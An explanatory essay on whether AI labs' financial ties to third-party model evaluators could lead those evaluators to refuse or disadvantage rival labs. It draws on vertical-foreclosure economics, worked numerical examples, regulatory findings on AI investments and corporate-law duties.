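# Do AI developers' investments in evaluation firms give those firms reason to shut out rival developers?

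## Who tests frontier AI models, who pays, and what could be withheld

An AI evaluator is an outside organisation that tests AI companies' models or makes the tests. Some evaluators are non-profits, others are venture-backed start-ups, and a few are government bodies. Most of their work concerns the frontier developers, or labs, that build the most capable general-purpose models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and a handful of others. Labs are also evaluators' customers and suppliers, and occasionally their shareholders. Since the labs compete with one another, an evaluator with one lab's money might have reason to withhold its tests, staff time or tools from the others. Whether it has such a reason, and whether independent management or the fear of losing everyone's trust outweighs it, depends a good deal on what the evaluator makes and what the lab has paid for.

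### What evaluators make and why labs want it

At its simplest, an evaluation is a series of questions or scenarios and a way of judging how the model responds. Some evaluations measure what a model can do, some look for bad behaviour such as lying, and others examine a company's safety procedures (NPR, *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026).

The most familiar product is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that lets people compare models. Vals AI, a for-profit start-up, builds benchmarks from the work of lawyers, bankers, engineers and doctors, and scores models on questions it keeps private. Questions or answers that an evaluator keeps from developers form a held-out set. If they leak into a model's training data, a high score may reflect only memorized answers. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) therefore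 advises evaluators to prefer private or newly written tasks.

LMArena, a popular ranking, shows visitors two unnamed models' answers to the same prompt, lets them vote for the one they prefer, and ranks the models by these votes. In pre-release tests, a lab gives an outside team access to an early version of a model. For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged outside tests of long autonomous work, scheming, laboratory planning in biology and offensive hacking. Evaluators also sell or lend diagnostic tools that developers can use to look for faults themselves. Vals AI has one that turns any GitHub repository into a custom coding benchmark, and Goodfire, in which Anthropic has invested, makes tools for inspecting a model's internal workings.

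Labs want these things for several purposes, and a refusal would hinder some purposes more than others. One purpose is to measure progress. *Series A* (Krishnan, 2026), which announces Vals AI's latest funding, describes AI research as "hill-climbing", in which researchers set a measurable goal, find where the model falls short, improve it and repeat. Another purpose is to find faults. The Frontier Model Forum, the big developers' industry body, wants outside assessors to check a lab's internal tests, investigate the same question by other methods and supply expertise that the lab lacks. Outside assessment sometimes changes what a lab does. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), outside reviewers criticised its method for estimating the worst misuse of its gpt-oss models, whose weights anyone can download, and OpenAI changed the method while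 preparing the models.

Labs also want to advertise their models. Krishnan reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI have all cited Vals AI's results in their model cards, the reports that developers publish with a new model (often called system cards). Buyers mostly cannot check a model's abilities, so they rely on scores. Dave, Truong and colleagues argue in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) that investors do too, and that capital flows to the high scorers. The law will add another motive. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that from January 2028 Illinois will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits.

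A lab that an evaluator turned away could still measure progress with its own tests, as labs already do a lot, but it could not give itself an outside endorsement. A refusal would therefore mostly hurt the lab's ability to convince other people, and would hurt its ability to build the model somewhat less.

### A small trade

Few organisations evaluate frontier AI models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a small number of specialised private evaluators, often focused on particular risks, and gives METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular as examples. It also names government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) counts twelve members in the AI Evaluator Forum, the field's association.

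Funding and revenue for AI evaluators have grown very fast in 2026, from a low base. Vals AI raised $40 million in August at a valuation of $400 million, and Krishnan says its revenue had grown eightfold compared with all of 2025. CNBC (2026) reported in October that the company had gone from eight employees to roughly 30 within the year. METR, a non-profit that studies whether developers might lose control of their AI systems, announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024. It still has fewer than 50 full-time staff. Large consultancies have also begun to enter the field, and Anthropic has hired Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business. The AI labs, by comparison, employ thousands of people and have raised tens of billions of dollars.

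With so few evaluators, a lab that lost one might struggle to replace it, especially in a niche such as biological weapons, where two or three teams have the skills. But a firm of 30 people also has few customers as large as these labs, and turning any of them away would cost it a lot. Public bodies could eventually give labs a little more choice of evaluator. In July 2026, NIST (2026), the US standards agency, described a new programme that tests volunteers' models on unreleased data and is meant to be a neutral host.

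### How labs' money reaches evaluators

Funding takes several forms, which give a lab quite different amounts of leverage. One can compare them by who can end the funding and what the evaluator would then lose.

| Tie | Who can end it | What the evaluator would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Equity | The investor, by selling its shares or sitting out the next funding round | Future capital and perhaps a customer; it keeps the money already invested |
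| Commissioned work (a lab pays for a new benchmark or study) | Either side, on the contract's terms; most often the project simply ends | The next commission, and possibly rights in the work |
| Fees (a lab pays for tests of its own model) | The lab, by hiring someone else for the next model | Revenue, and often the early look at the model that came with the job |
| Free model access or computing credits | The lab, usually at will | The means to test unreleased models at all, and cheap testing of released ones |
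| Donations from people who own shares in a lab | The donor or the donor's foundation | General running costs |

Equity is the hardest tie to undo, because a shareholder cannot ask for its money back and the evaluator cannot easily return it. A shareholder can influence the evaluator through votes, a board seat or the prospect of more investment, but a minority stake (less than half of the company) may carry none of these. Meta's stake in Scale AI, a data company that also makes benchmarks, is the best-known example of such a tie. The venture firm a16z led Vals AI's August funding round, and no frontier developer is among the investors Vals named. AEF-1, a voluntary standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, does not forbid developers from owning stakes in evaluators, but it requires an evaluator to disclose ownership by a competitor of the company it is testing. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing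 Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects that the standard does not expressly bar such a competitor from controlling the evaluator.

Commissioned work is easier to see in the records of Epoch AI, a non-profit research group. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists paid or joint projects with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, including the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, which OpenAI commissioned. Working with four competitors suggests that Epoch AI does not serve one developer exclusively. It has also received about $48 million in grants from the foundation Coefficient Giving since June 2022, including $22.7 million in October 2026. Epoch AI does not publish how much the labs pay for commissions, so their share of its income is not public, but with grants of that size, losing one commission would be unlikely to threaten its survival.

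Fees are more routine. OpenAI offers all its outside assessors compensation, either as direct payment or as credits for using its models, though some decline it. It says no payment ever depends on the result. That rule is sensible, but it covers only the current job, and the evaluator may also be thinking about future work. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that an auditor might ask after an unfavourable report, "Is my business going to dry up?" Anthropic, which pays Accenture directly for Faculty's work, has said that in the long run funding should come from pooled or government sources.

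Free access may be the strongest tie between evaluators and developers, though it looks like the mildest. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) sorts evaluators' resources by whether the provider can withdraw them at will. It treats a philanthropic grant as under the evaluator's control for the period it covers, but a developer's credits as only partly so. Credits matter because testing an AI agent (a model that works through many steps with tools) is expensive. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) gives the example of a web-browsing benchmark on which a single run cost $1,577. Even METR, which takes no money from AI companies, uses what it calls "significant free tokens" from them. Before a model is released, evaluators also need the developer's permission to test it, however much money they have. They are in a much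 better position after release. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists assessments of two DeepSeek models in early 2025 in which DeepSeek had no part.

Donations are the most indirect of these ties. A donor who owns shares in a lab gets richer if that lab beats its rivals, but the lab has no formal say over the gift, and the evaluator may not know what the donor owns. Bak-Coleman complains that AEF-1 lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Donations can also stop abruptly. Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on AI safety methods, reported revenue of $10 million in 2023 and $22,060 in 2024, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, and kept going by spending its reserves. An organisation in that position would have reason to listen to a donor, though these figures are not evidence that any donor asked Redwood for anything.

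### What an evaluator could keep from a rival

In most writing on evaluation, "access" means what a developer lets an evaluator see, such as models, training records, code or staff. This access is usually scarce. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that most outside evaluations have not reached developers' live internal systems. Rivals' access is what an evaluator lets its funder's competitors have, and the evaluator controls it. A lab could try to trade one for the other, for example by offering a deeper look at its models in return for priority over its competitors, but an evaluator can have extensive access to developers' systems and still give rivals none.

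Economists call it foreclosure when a firm denies competitors an input they need, or supplies it on worse terms. For an evaluator, the most obvious such input is a benchmark's questions and answers. Keeping these secret is not in itself evidence of foreclosure, since a held-out set is supposed to be secret from every developer. Dave and colleagues found some theoretical support for this secrecy in a computer simulation of the market, with six model-makers and 51 groups of customers. Private held-out tests brought scores closer to customers' satisfaction on most benchmarks, though further from it on a few. Foreclosure would be a concern if the funder had the questions and its competitors did not. FrontierMath raised this concern because OpenAI had most of the problems and solutions, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recounts.

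Evaluators could also withhold testing slots, which would be less visible. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a model's release. SecureBio had four business days with one OpenAI model, although AEF-1 suggests that at least 20 are often necessary. If two labs launch within the same two weeks, a team of a few dozen people may have to test one lab's model second. That lab would then release its model without the result, even though no one had refused to test it.

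LMArena shows that an evaluator can ration this kind of input very unevenly. Researchers analysed 2.8 million of its head-to-head contests and estimated that Google had received 19.2% of all the data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models (which anyone can download) shared 29.7%, according to Live Science's *AI benchmarking platform is helping top companies rig their model performances* (2025). That is an average of about 0.36% per open model, although the Google and OpenAI figures each cover all of a company's models. The researchers blamed policies that favoured a few big providers, but their findings do not establish that an investor asked for this treatment.

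An evaluator could also license a diagnostic tool only to its funder, charge the funder's competitors more for it, or give them an older version. It could show the funder its model's rank and the tasks the model failed, weeks before other developers get the same results for their own models.

### Refusal, leaks and leniency

People who worry about evaluators' independence often conflate three harms: refusing to serve the funder's rivals, passing rivals' secrets to the funder, and scoring the funder's models too generously. The subject here is the first, which should be considered separately because the other two leave different evidence and need different remedies.

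Lenient scoring gets most of the attention. Andrew Freedman, who heads the policy non-profit Fathom, told CNBC that evaluators dependent on the big labs for revenue could "start rubber-stamping stuff". That would harm the public and buyers, who would think a model safer or better than it is. An evaluator could score leniently while serving every lab on the same terms, or score its funder honestly while refusing to test anyone else's models.

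Leaks concern information that an evaluator already holds. To test a model before release, an evaluator may have to learn things that competitors would want to know, and it has secrets of its own, especially its held-out questions. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that outside evaluation needs to protect both sides and that current methods protect the evaluator particularly poorly. Engineers are making some progress on this. In a pilot with AVERI, an institute that promotes AI auditing, Google could not see the evaluator's test prompts, according to MINT Research. But a secure channel like this only helps a lab that the evaluator has agreed to test.

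Refusing rivals can reduce the risk of leaks, because an evaluator that worked only for its funder would have no rivals' secrets to leak. If the evaluator accepted rivals, they might still leave for fear of what the funder could learn. This is rival withdrawal, and although it is the competitor's choice, it can look just like a refusal to anyone who sees only the client list.

### What the system cards reveal about funding

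*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a 2026 mapping study, is the broadest attempt so far to trace the funding. It lists every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards for frontier models and matches each one to the organisation responsible and that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations mapped, the labs did 68% (roughly 350) internally, and other organisations were responsible for about 165.

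The same outside evaluators work with several developers, and some receive funding from developers whose models they help to evaluate. Their funding comes largely from the same small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources. The study found that this funding was significantly more concentrated than it would be if it were distributed at random.

Some evaluators test models from more than one developer, which is probably the most useful finding on whether rivals are shut out. It is evidence against the idea that each lab has a captive evaluator. Other records show the same overlap. METR's list of assessments includes partnerships on both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, and Apollo Research appears more than once among the pre-release testers in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). Still, an evaluator can serve two labs and give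 one of them better terms, which a count of names would not show.

The study covers only funding that evaluators and funders disclose, and the gaps are probably large. Epoch AI is more open than most, yet it lists only donations of $70,000 or more and may leave out engagements under $30,000. OpenAI says that some assessors decline its payments but doesn't say which ones accept them. Lists of grants seldom include free credits, and readers can learn little from a foundation's name about the shares its donors own. Undisclosed payments from labs make evaluators look more independent than they are, so the study's count of developer-funded evaluators is best read as a minimum. The effect of full disclosure on the finding about concentration is harder to guess, because the undisclosed money might come from new funders or from the same few sources.

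System cards also omit tests that outsiders run and publish on their own, such as METR's tests of DeepSeek models. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Goswami and colleagues, 2025) covers some of these, because it examines both developers' own and third-party evaluations of matters such as bias and privacy. Neither kind of survey can detect a refusal, because both record only tests that somebody ran. If an evaluator turned a lab away, or offered it a slot after the launch date, the lab's system card would name another evaluator or none. The card would look the same if the lab had chosen not to use that evaluator.

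## The case that a developer's money gives an evaluator reason to disadvantage rivals

Outsiders can rarely see an evaluator refuse a lab, so the argument that refusals are likely rests mostly on economic reasoning about who would gain from a refusal, who would lose and who would decide. Economists have studied similar cases in television, oil and railways. They call a firm that supplies an input "upstream" and a firm that uses it "downstream", so evaluators are upstream and labs are downstream. A downstream firm that buys its supplier is vertically integrated with it, and one that buys only some of the supplier's shares is partially integrated.

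### Why a supplier would turn customers away

A supplier that refuses a paying customer loses the sale, so an independent supplier has little reason to refuse one. But if one customer owns the supplier, refusing that customer's competitor may be worth the lost sale, because it weakens the competitor.

Ordover, Saloner and Salop (1990), in *Equilibrium Vertical Foreclosure*, built a model to check this reasoning and the objections to it. Two suppliers sell the same input to two downstream firms. One supplier merges with one of the downstream firms and stops selling to the other, which must then buy from the remaining supplier. That supplier, now without competition, raises its price. This increases the rival's costs, and the merged firm gains in the final market. They found that foreclosure can be an equilibrium, meaning that no firm would do better by changing its own behaviour alone.

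The result depends on whether the merged firm can commit to the refusal. Critics thought this unrealistic because, once the remaining supplier has raised its price, the merged firm could undercut it slightly and take the sale. If everyone expects that, the price never rises. *Partial Vertical Integration, Ownership Structure, and Foreclosure* (Levy, Spiegel and Gilo, 2018) reports that Ordover and his co-authors replied to the critics and that other economists later built models that avoid the problem. The rival may also respond by merging with the remaining supplier, which limits what the first pair can gain.

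The commitment assumption does not fit evaluators well. Labs release new models every few months, and each release gives the evaluator another chance to sell to a lab it previously turned away. A refusal would last only if something such as an investor's control or a contract enforced it.

Levy and colleagues' own model is a better match in another respect, because its suppliers each offer a different input. It has two downstream firms and any number of suppliers. A downstream firm's profit rises with the number of inputs it has and falls with the number its rival has. Their example is cable television, where viewers want many channels. Evaluators also specialise, and a lab that can cite tests of cyberattack skills, biology and legal work has more to show than a lab that can cite only one. If one downstream firm owns all of a supplier, it shuts out its rival when its gain downstream, G, is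 at least as large as the supplier's loss, L. The gain is smaller than it first looks, because the favoured firm becomes more eager to buy other inputs as its rival weakens, and the other suppliers charge it more.

There is some evidence that firms behave this way. The closest parallel Levy and colleagues cite is a 2005 study by Hastings and Gilbert, which found that an oil refiner with its own petrol stations charged higher wholesale prices in cities where it competed more with independent stations. Five other studies found that cable companies with their own channels tended to exclude other people's channels, though in those cases the buyer was shutting out suppliers. A railway case points the other way. Reiffen found in 1998 that shares in Chicago Northwestern, a smaller railway, rose on news that made Union Pacific's control of it more likely. The shares should have fallen if Union Pacific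 had meant to use that control to block competing lines.

### Owning shares and having control

A lab that invests in an evaluator will usually buy only part of it. *Competitive Effects of Partial Ownership* (Salop and O'Brien, 2000) sets out a framework for such cases that separates financial interest, which is a shareholder's portion of the profits, from corporate control, which is the power to make the company's decisions. A shareholder can have a lot of one and little of the other.

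Salop and O'Brien's best-known result is that owning part of a competitor and controlling its prices can harm customers more than a complete merger would. In the extreme case, the owner might stop selling the competitor's product to raise profits on its own, because it would keep all of the extra profit and bear only a fraction of the competitor's loss. The result concerns ownership among competitors, but the same imbalance can arise when a customer controls its supplier.

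For suppliers, Levy and colleagues turn this into a formula. A downstream firm that controls a supplier and owns a share α of it will shut out its rival if G ≥ αL, where G is the downstream firm's gain and L is the supplier's loss. With full ownership, α is 1 and the condition is the earlier one. With a 30% share, the gain has to cover only 30% of the loss, and the supplier's other shareholders bear the rest without receiving any of the gain.

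In the basic version of the model, control is all or nothing, and a shareholder gets it on reaching some minimum stake. Everyone knows the profits at issue, and decisions to refuse rivals are public and irreversible. Under these assumptions, a supplier with many small shareholders is the easiest to turn against the buyer's rivals, because the buyer can stop at the minimum stake and bear as little as possible of the loss from refusing them. A supplier with one controlling owner is harder to capture, because that owner will want compensation for the damage to their whole stake, even if they sell only part of it.

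The stake needed to control a company can be well under half. Levy and colleagues calculate from figures on American shareholder voting in 2015 that 41.5% of the shares would on average secure a majority of the votes cast, and 29.1% in companies worth less than $300 million. In Britain, the Competition Commission concluded that the broadcaster BSkyB could materially influence its competitor ITV with 17.9%. These companies had many shareholders who didn't vote. A start-up evaluator typically has a few founders and venture funds, who do vote, and control depends on classes of shares, board seats and the investors' agreement. A lab with 10% of such a company might control it through special voting rights, but more often would have no control.

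Economists haven't settled how ownership translates into control (O'Brien 2019, *The Competitive Effects of Common Ownership*), so predicting an evaluator's behavior requires its governance documents as well as the size of the investor's stake.

### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose a lab has invested in an evaluator, and a rival lab asks the evaluator to test its new model. Refusing would cost the evaluator L in lost business from the rival. It would also cost the evaluator P, the expected loss from other customers trusting it less. P depends partly on whether those customers find out. The investing lab would gain G. It owns a share s of the evaluator's profits, so its part of the evaluator's loss is s(L + P).

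If the lab controls the evaluator, it compares its gain with its part of the loss, and refuses the rival if

G > s(L + P).

If managers are independent of the lab and it offers them nothing, they weigh a loss of L + P from refusing a rival against a gain of zero. They therefore never refuse, however much the lab wants them to.

But the lab might offer the evaluator something in return, such as renewed work or computing credits, worth B. The evaluator's other owners are better off if B is greater than L + P. The lab pays B, but as a shareholder it gets back a share s of it, so the net cost to the lab is (1 − s)B plus its part of the loss, s(L + P). At the lowest payment the others would accept, where B equals L + P, these two costs add up to exactly L + P. The share s cancels out. A bargain that suits both sides therefore exists when

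G > L + P,

whatever the size of the lab's stake. A lab with no shares could make the same bargain.

Now let L be $10 million, P $20 million and G $12 million, so that a refusal costs the evaluator $30 million in all.

| Who decides | G must exceed | Threshold ($ million) | Outcome when G is 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab with control and 100% of the profits | L + P | 30 | Evaluator serves the rival |
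| Lab with control and 49% | 0.49(L + P) | 14.7 | Evaluator serves the rival |
| Lab with control and 10% | 0.10(L + P) | 3 | Evaluator refuses |
| Independent managers, offered nothing | No gain is enough | None | Evaluator serves the rival |
| Independent managers, with a payment to the company | L + P | 30 | Evaluator serves the rival |

With these numbers, a bargain with independent managers fails by a wide margin. It would work only if P fell below $2 million, bringing the evaluator's total cost below $12 million. When managers are independent, the conclusion therefore depends on how much trust one thinks the evaluator would lose. That estimate matters less when a lab has control and a small stake. With a 10% stake, the lab would prefer that the evaluator serve its rival only if P rose above $110 million.

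Investors often have only partial control, so in a second version of Levy and colleagues' model, the supplier's managers give some weight to the investor's interests and the rest to those of the other shareholders. In the example above, a lab with a 10% stake would get the refusal it wants only if the managers gave its interests a weight of at least 77%. Managers would probably give much less weight to an investor they merely listen to at board meetings.

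### Why a small stake with control is more dangerous

If both control the evaluator, a lab with a 10% stake is a greater threat to rivals than a lab with 49%, which is about what Meta holds in Scale AI. In this example, refusing a rival earns the lab $12 million and loses the evaluator $30 million. The 10% owner bears only $3 million of that loss, so it comes out $9 million ahead, while the evaluator's other shareholders lose $27 million. The 49% owner loses $14.7 million on its shares and ends up $2.7 million worse off. In both cases, the lab and the other shareholders together lose $18 million. With these numbers, a controlling lab refuses its rival whenever its stake is below 40%.

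A rule that only limited the size of stakes could therefore do harm. A lab that cut its holding from 49% to 10% but kept control would have more reason to shut out rivals than before. If the lab instead kept its shares but gave up control, it could no longer order the evaluator to refuse rivals and would have to bargain for a refusal.

The other shareholders have reason to object to the refusal, since they bear most of its cost. Levy and colleagues accept that the problem would vanish if the law protected such shareholders effectively, but they report that regulators doubt that it does. When News Corp bought 34% of Hughes, the owner of a satellite television service, in 2003, the US communications regulator would not rely on company law to prevent foreclosure. Many countries, including most in Europe, require anyone who buys a large controlling stake, typically 30% to 33%, to offer to buy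 out the remaining shareholders. In the model this restores the full-ownership condition, because no other shareholders remain to subsidise the refusal. The United States has no such rule. The venture funds behind an evaluator may be better able to protect themselves than small shareholders in a listed company, because they are few and can negotiate vetoes before investing.

A lab that controls an evaluator might make it test the lab's models at a discount, which moves money from the other shareholders to the lab. Economists call this tunnelling. In the basic model of Levy and colleagues, tunnelling doesn't affect the incentive to shut out rivals. *Foreclosure and Tunneling with Partial Vertical Ownership* finds that it can, and that partial ownership may make shutting out rivals more, equally or less attractive than a full merger would, depending on how shareholder protection and pricing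 rules limit the owner's ability to extract profits. A lab that could extract nearly all of an evaluator's earnings would bear nearly all of the loss when those earnings fell. So the conclusion about small stakes is strongest where the lab controls whom the evaluator serves but can't easily take its profits.

### Ways around independent managers

The bargain in the illustration assumes that the lab pays the evaluator as a whole, but it would be cheaper to pay only the person who decides. Suppose a founder controls the evaluator with 25% of the shares, and the lab already owns 10% without control. If the lab buys the founder out, it has to compensate the founder for 25% of the $30 million loss and bear another 10% itself. The total is $10.5 million, less than the lab's $12 million gain. The owners of the other 65% lose $19.5 million without compensation.

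Levy and colleagues analyze investors who start with a small passive stake. When one owner has control, a hostile takeover is worthwhile only if the investor's gain covers the combined loss on that owner's stake and its own. An existing passive stake therefore makes such a takeover slightly less attractive to a lab, since the lab already bears part of the damage. If the founder owned 25% and the lab nothing, the lab's gain would have to cover only $7.5 million. When several large shareholders hold control together, as in many start-ups, the same condition applies to their combined stakes, although the investor can sometimes buy the shares for less by threatening each holder with a deal that leaves them out.

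A lab's controlling shareholder could also buy the evaluator through another company. Suppose they own half of the lab and 20% of a holding company, which buys control of the evaluator with a 49% stake. If refusing the rival earns the lab $12 million and loses the evaluator $30 million, the shareholder's share of the gain is $6 million, and their share of the loss is 20% of 49% of $30 million, or about $2.9 million. The shareholder profits from the refusal, whereas the lab would have lost money on it if it had bought the 49% itself. Levy and colleagues show that such a shareholder does best by buying through whichever of their companies they own the least of. Disclosure rules that covered only the lab's own holdings would not reveal this arrangement.

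Instead of offering a new payment, a lab could threaten to withdraw the free credits and early access it already gives an evaluator. An evaluator that depends on them might give in if losing them would cost it more than the $30 million it would lose by refusing the rival. But the evaluator would have to believe the threat, and a lab that carried it out would also lose the outside tests it wanted.

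These calculations all assume that the evaluator refuses to test the rival, which is the most expensive way to disadvantage it. Giving the rival a later testing slot might cost the evaluator only $2 million, because the evaluator would keep the customer and few people would notice. If being tested first were worth $3 million to the investing lab, even independent managers could profitably agree to the delay. The economics therefore gives more reason to expect favouritism over dates, prices and early results than outright refusal.

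### What limits the gain

If the rival can use another evaluator, it loses little and the investing lab gains little. In Ordover and colleagues' model, the investing firm gains only if the rival has to pay the remaining supplier a higher price. In Levy and colleagues' model, it gains only if losing the input reduces what the rival can offer its customers. Neither condition is likely to hold for a general coding benchmark, because several evaluators could supply one and a lab could build its own. The conditions are more plausible for specialised work such as testing for biological weapons skills, where few teams are qualified, or for a ranking so popular that buyers ask about it by name. The rival mostly loses an outside endorsement, so G is likely to come from the rival's weaker reputation with customers, investors or regulators, and only if they notice that the endorsement is missing.

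Other labs also share the gain without bearing any of the cost. The models above have only two downstream firms, so any business one loses can go only to the other. Frontier AI has at least five large competitors. Suppose that a refusal costs the rival $12 million in business, which is split equally among the four other labs. The investing lab then gains $3 million, just too little to justify the refusal even if it controls the evaluator and holds a 10% stake. The lab could keep more of the gain by having the evaluator refuse all four competitors, but the evaluator would then lose four customers, and the refusals would clearly be deliberate rather than a scheduling problem.

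Labs are vastly larger than evaluators, and a lab that invests in an evaluator can't lose more than the value of its shares if the evaluator refuses a rival. If a lab controlled a company worth as much as Vals AI ($400 million) with 10% of the shares, it could lose at most $40 million on them. A frontier lab might gain more than that from a single large contract that a rival failed to win. But without evidence on whether a missing benchmark result has ever decided such a contract, nobody can put a realistic figure on G.

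The same problem affects this whole branch of economics. *The Antitrust Treatment of Vertical Restraints Beyond the Possibility Theorems* (2017) argues that the field's models are mostly possibility theorems, which prove that harm can occur under certain assumptions, with little discussion of when those assumptions hold in practice. Advocates can then pick whichever model supports their position. This warning applies to evaluators too. The models show that a lab with control of an evaluator and a small stake in it could rationally shut out its rivals, and they identify the facts that would make this likely, but they don't show that any lab is in that position.

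### What the FTC found in the AI industry

The best documentary evidence on investors' power in AI comes from cloud providers' investments in developers rather than developers' investments in evaluators. In January 2025, staff at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US competition regulator, published *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*. The study covers Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, in which Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion, and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic, in which they had invested $8 billion and $2.55 billion. The staff used the agency's legal power to demand internal documents, and reported much of what they found without naming the company concerned.

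Microsoft, Amazon and Google have invested in labs that they supply with computing power, the reverse of a lab investing in an evaluator that serves it. A supplier can refuse the lab's competitors without controlling the lab, because it already decides whom to serve. But it bears the whole loss from the refused sales and receives only its share of the lab's gain. In the model of Levy and colleagues, it refuses only if αG ≥ L, where α is its stake, G is the lab's gain and L is its own loss. With a 10% stake, the gain has to be at least ten times the loss. A small stake is therefore reassuring here, although it is a warning sign when a lab controls an evaluator. The shares may understate the investors' interest, however, because the partnerships also gave them part of the labs' revenue and committed the labs to spend billions on their cloud services.

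The FTC staff found that the investors' control rights varied a good deal. According to press reports the staff cited, Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic carried no votes. Microsoft had an observer's seat on OpenAI's board until 2024. At least one partnership let the investor's executives consult with or advise the lab, and at least one gave the investor advance notice of important decisions. The staff thought such rights might let investors influence the labs, but noted that they had used them to different extents.

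Several of the agreements restricted the labs' dealings with other cloud providers or companies, and some gave the investor exclusive or preferential treatment. OpenAI had publicly named Microsoft its exclusive cloud provider. In at least one partnership, the lab effectively could not release a new model on its own before launching it on the investor's cloud. The investors got these terms by contract, without taking the labs over. This makes it more believable that a lab could ask an evaluator for similar privileges, though an evaluator that sells impartial evaluations has more to lose by agreeing than a lab that needs computing power.

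The evidence on access to inputs is thinner. The FTC staff wrote that a cloud company might consider limiting the computing power available to its partner's competitors, and that the effect on competition would depend on what substitutes those competitors had. The documents they obtained showed a shortage of specialised chips. One cloud company wrote in 2023 that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed them for short periods. But the staff did not report that the company had turned the start-ups away to help its partner, and they said that analysing the partnerships' effect on competition was beyond the scope of their work.

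Two of the agency's commissioners thought even the cautious discussion of inputs went too far. Andrew Ferguson, joined by Melissa Holyoak, voted to publish the study but dissented from its section on possible consequences (*Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, 2025). Ferguson argued that a quick study of three partnerships could not support broad conclusions about the industry, and that readers should skip the section or treat it with "tremendous skepticism". This is a reasonable objection to the passage on withheld computing power, which describes an incentive but no observed refusal. It does not apply to the exclusivity terms, which the staff took from the companies' own documents and public statements.

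## The case that independent management and reputation are enough

An evaluator's managers never gain by refusing a rival lab if they are independent and the investing lab offers them nothing. Defenders of labs' investments think most real cases are like this. Their argument about control is that managers have no reason to do what an investor wants, and their argument about reputation is that the investor couldn't afford to pay them to do it.

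### Managers who choose their own customers

Operational control is the power to decide whom a company serves, on what terms, and what it publishes. If an evaluator's managers have this power and a lab merely owns shares, a rival lab that wants a test is a customer like any other. The evaluator collects the rival's fee and does not bear the loss if the rival then takes business from the investing lab. In a model by Hunold and Schluetter, economists who study shareholdings between suppliers and customers, a shareholder's influence is what makes a company act as if it owned part of the shareholder's business.

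Company law supports this view, at least in Delaware, where many American start-ups incorporate. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, Laster (2024), a judge of Delaware's Court of Chancery, dismissed a Meta shareholder's claim that the company's directors should consider how its conduct affects shareholders' other investments. Laster held that directors owe duties to stockholders "as investors in that corporation". An investing lab's profits from selling models are separate from its stake in the evaluator, so the evaluator's directors have no duty to increase them.

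A director appointed by the lab has the same duties. Morris James, a Delaware law firm, quotes a 1987 ruling that directors owe "fidelity to the corporation and all of its shareholders", and no special duty to the class of shareholders that elected them. In 2009 the Court of Chancery let shareholders pursue a complaint about directors designated by investors.

These duties have limits. Laster pointed out that a company can tailor them in its certificate of incorporation, so a lab could ask for different ones as a condition of investing. Enforcing them also requires a shareholder to discover the favouritism and sue. And the duties rule out only favours to the investor for which the evaluator gets nothing in return. A director entirely loyal to the evaluator could still accept the bargain described in the previous section, because the evaluator would benefit overall.

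Google's investment in the AI lab Anthropic offers some evidence that an investor can leave managers alone. In *Alphabet Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), the UK's competition regulator, the CMA, examined whether Google had gained "material influence" over Anthropic. Google had a motive to use such influence, since its Gemini models compete with Anthropic's Claude. But its shares carried no votes and it had no seat on the board. It had a right to consult and advise Anthropic's managers on significant business issues, but so did other investors, whose interests might differ from Google's. Anthropic also bought computing power from Amazon and raised money from several sources. The CMA read the companies' internal documents and found no evidence that Anthropic deferred to Google's interests when setting its commercial policy.

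Anthropic has made the control argument about itself. It told the CMA that it does not consider the effects on its investors' other businesses when setting its commercial strategy. It also told Mobile World Live that having investors does not make its governance less independent or limit its "freedom to partner with others". Any company in its position would say this, and the CMA's reading of the documents is better evidence.

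The same regulator's findings on Microsoft and OpenAI were less reassuring. According to *Open and shut*, an account of that inquiry by the law firm Macfarlanes, internal documents showed Microsoft using its position as OpenAI's largest investor to exert considerable influence over commercial policy, although its vetoes were only "typical financial investor protections". One likely reason for the difference is that Anthropic had other large backers and suppliers, whereas OpenAI had for years relied mainly on Microsoft. An evaluator with one large backer is in a position more like OpenAI's, even if that backer has no votes.

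### What the usual safeguards protect

Companies that take a competitor's or customer's money tend to offer the same few assurances. Each protects a different decision.

| Safeguard | Decision it protects | What the investor can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Non-voting shares | Electing directors, selling the company, changing its charter | Advise the managers, or decline to invest again |
| No board seat | Appointing the chief executive, approving budgets and large contracts | Press its views informally, especially if it is also a big customer |
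| Data barriers | Who sees rivals' unreleased models and results, and the held-out questions | Ask the evaluator not to take the rival on at all |
| Editorial independence | What the evaluator publishes about a model it has tested | Influence which models it tests, and when |

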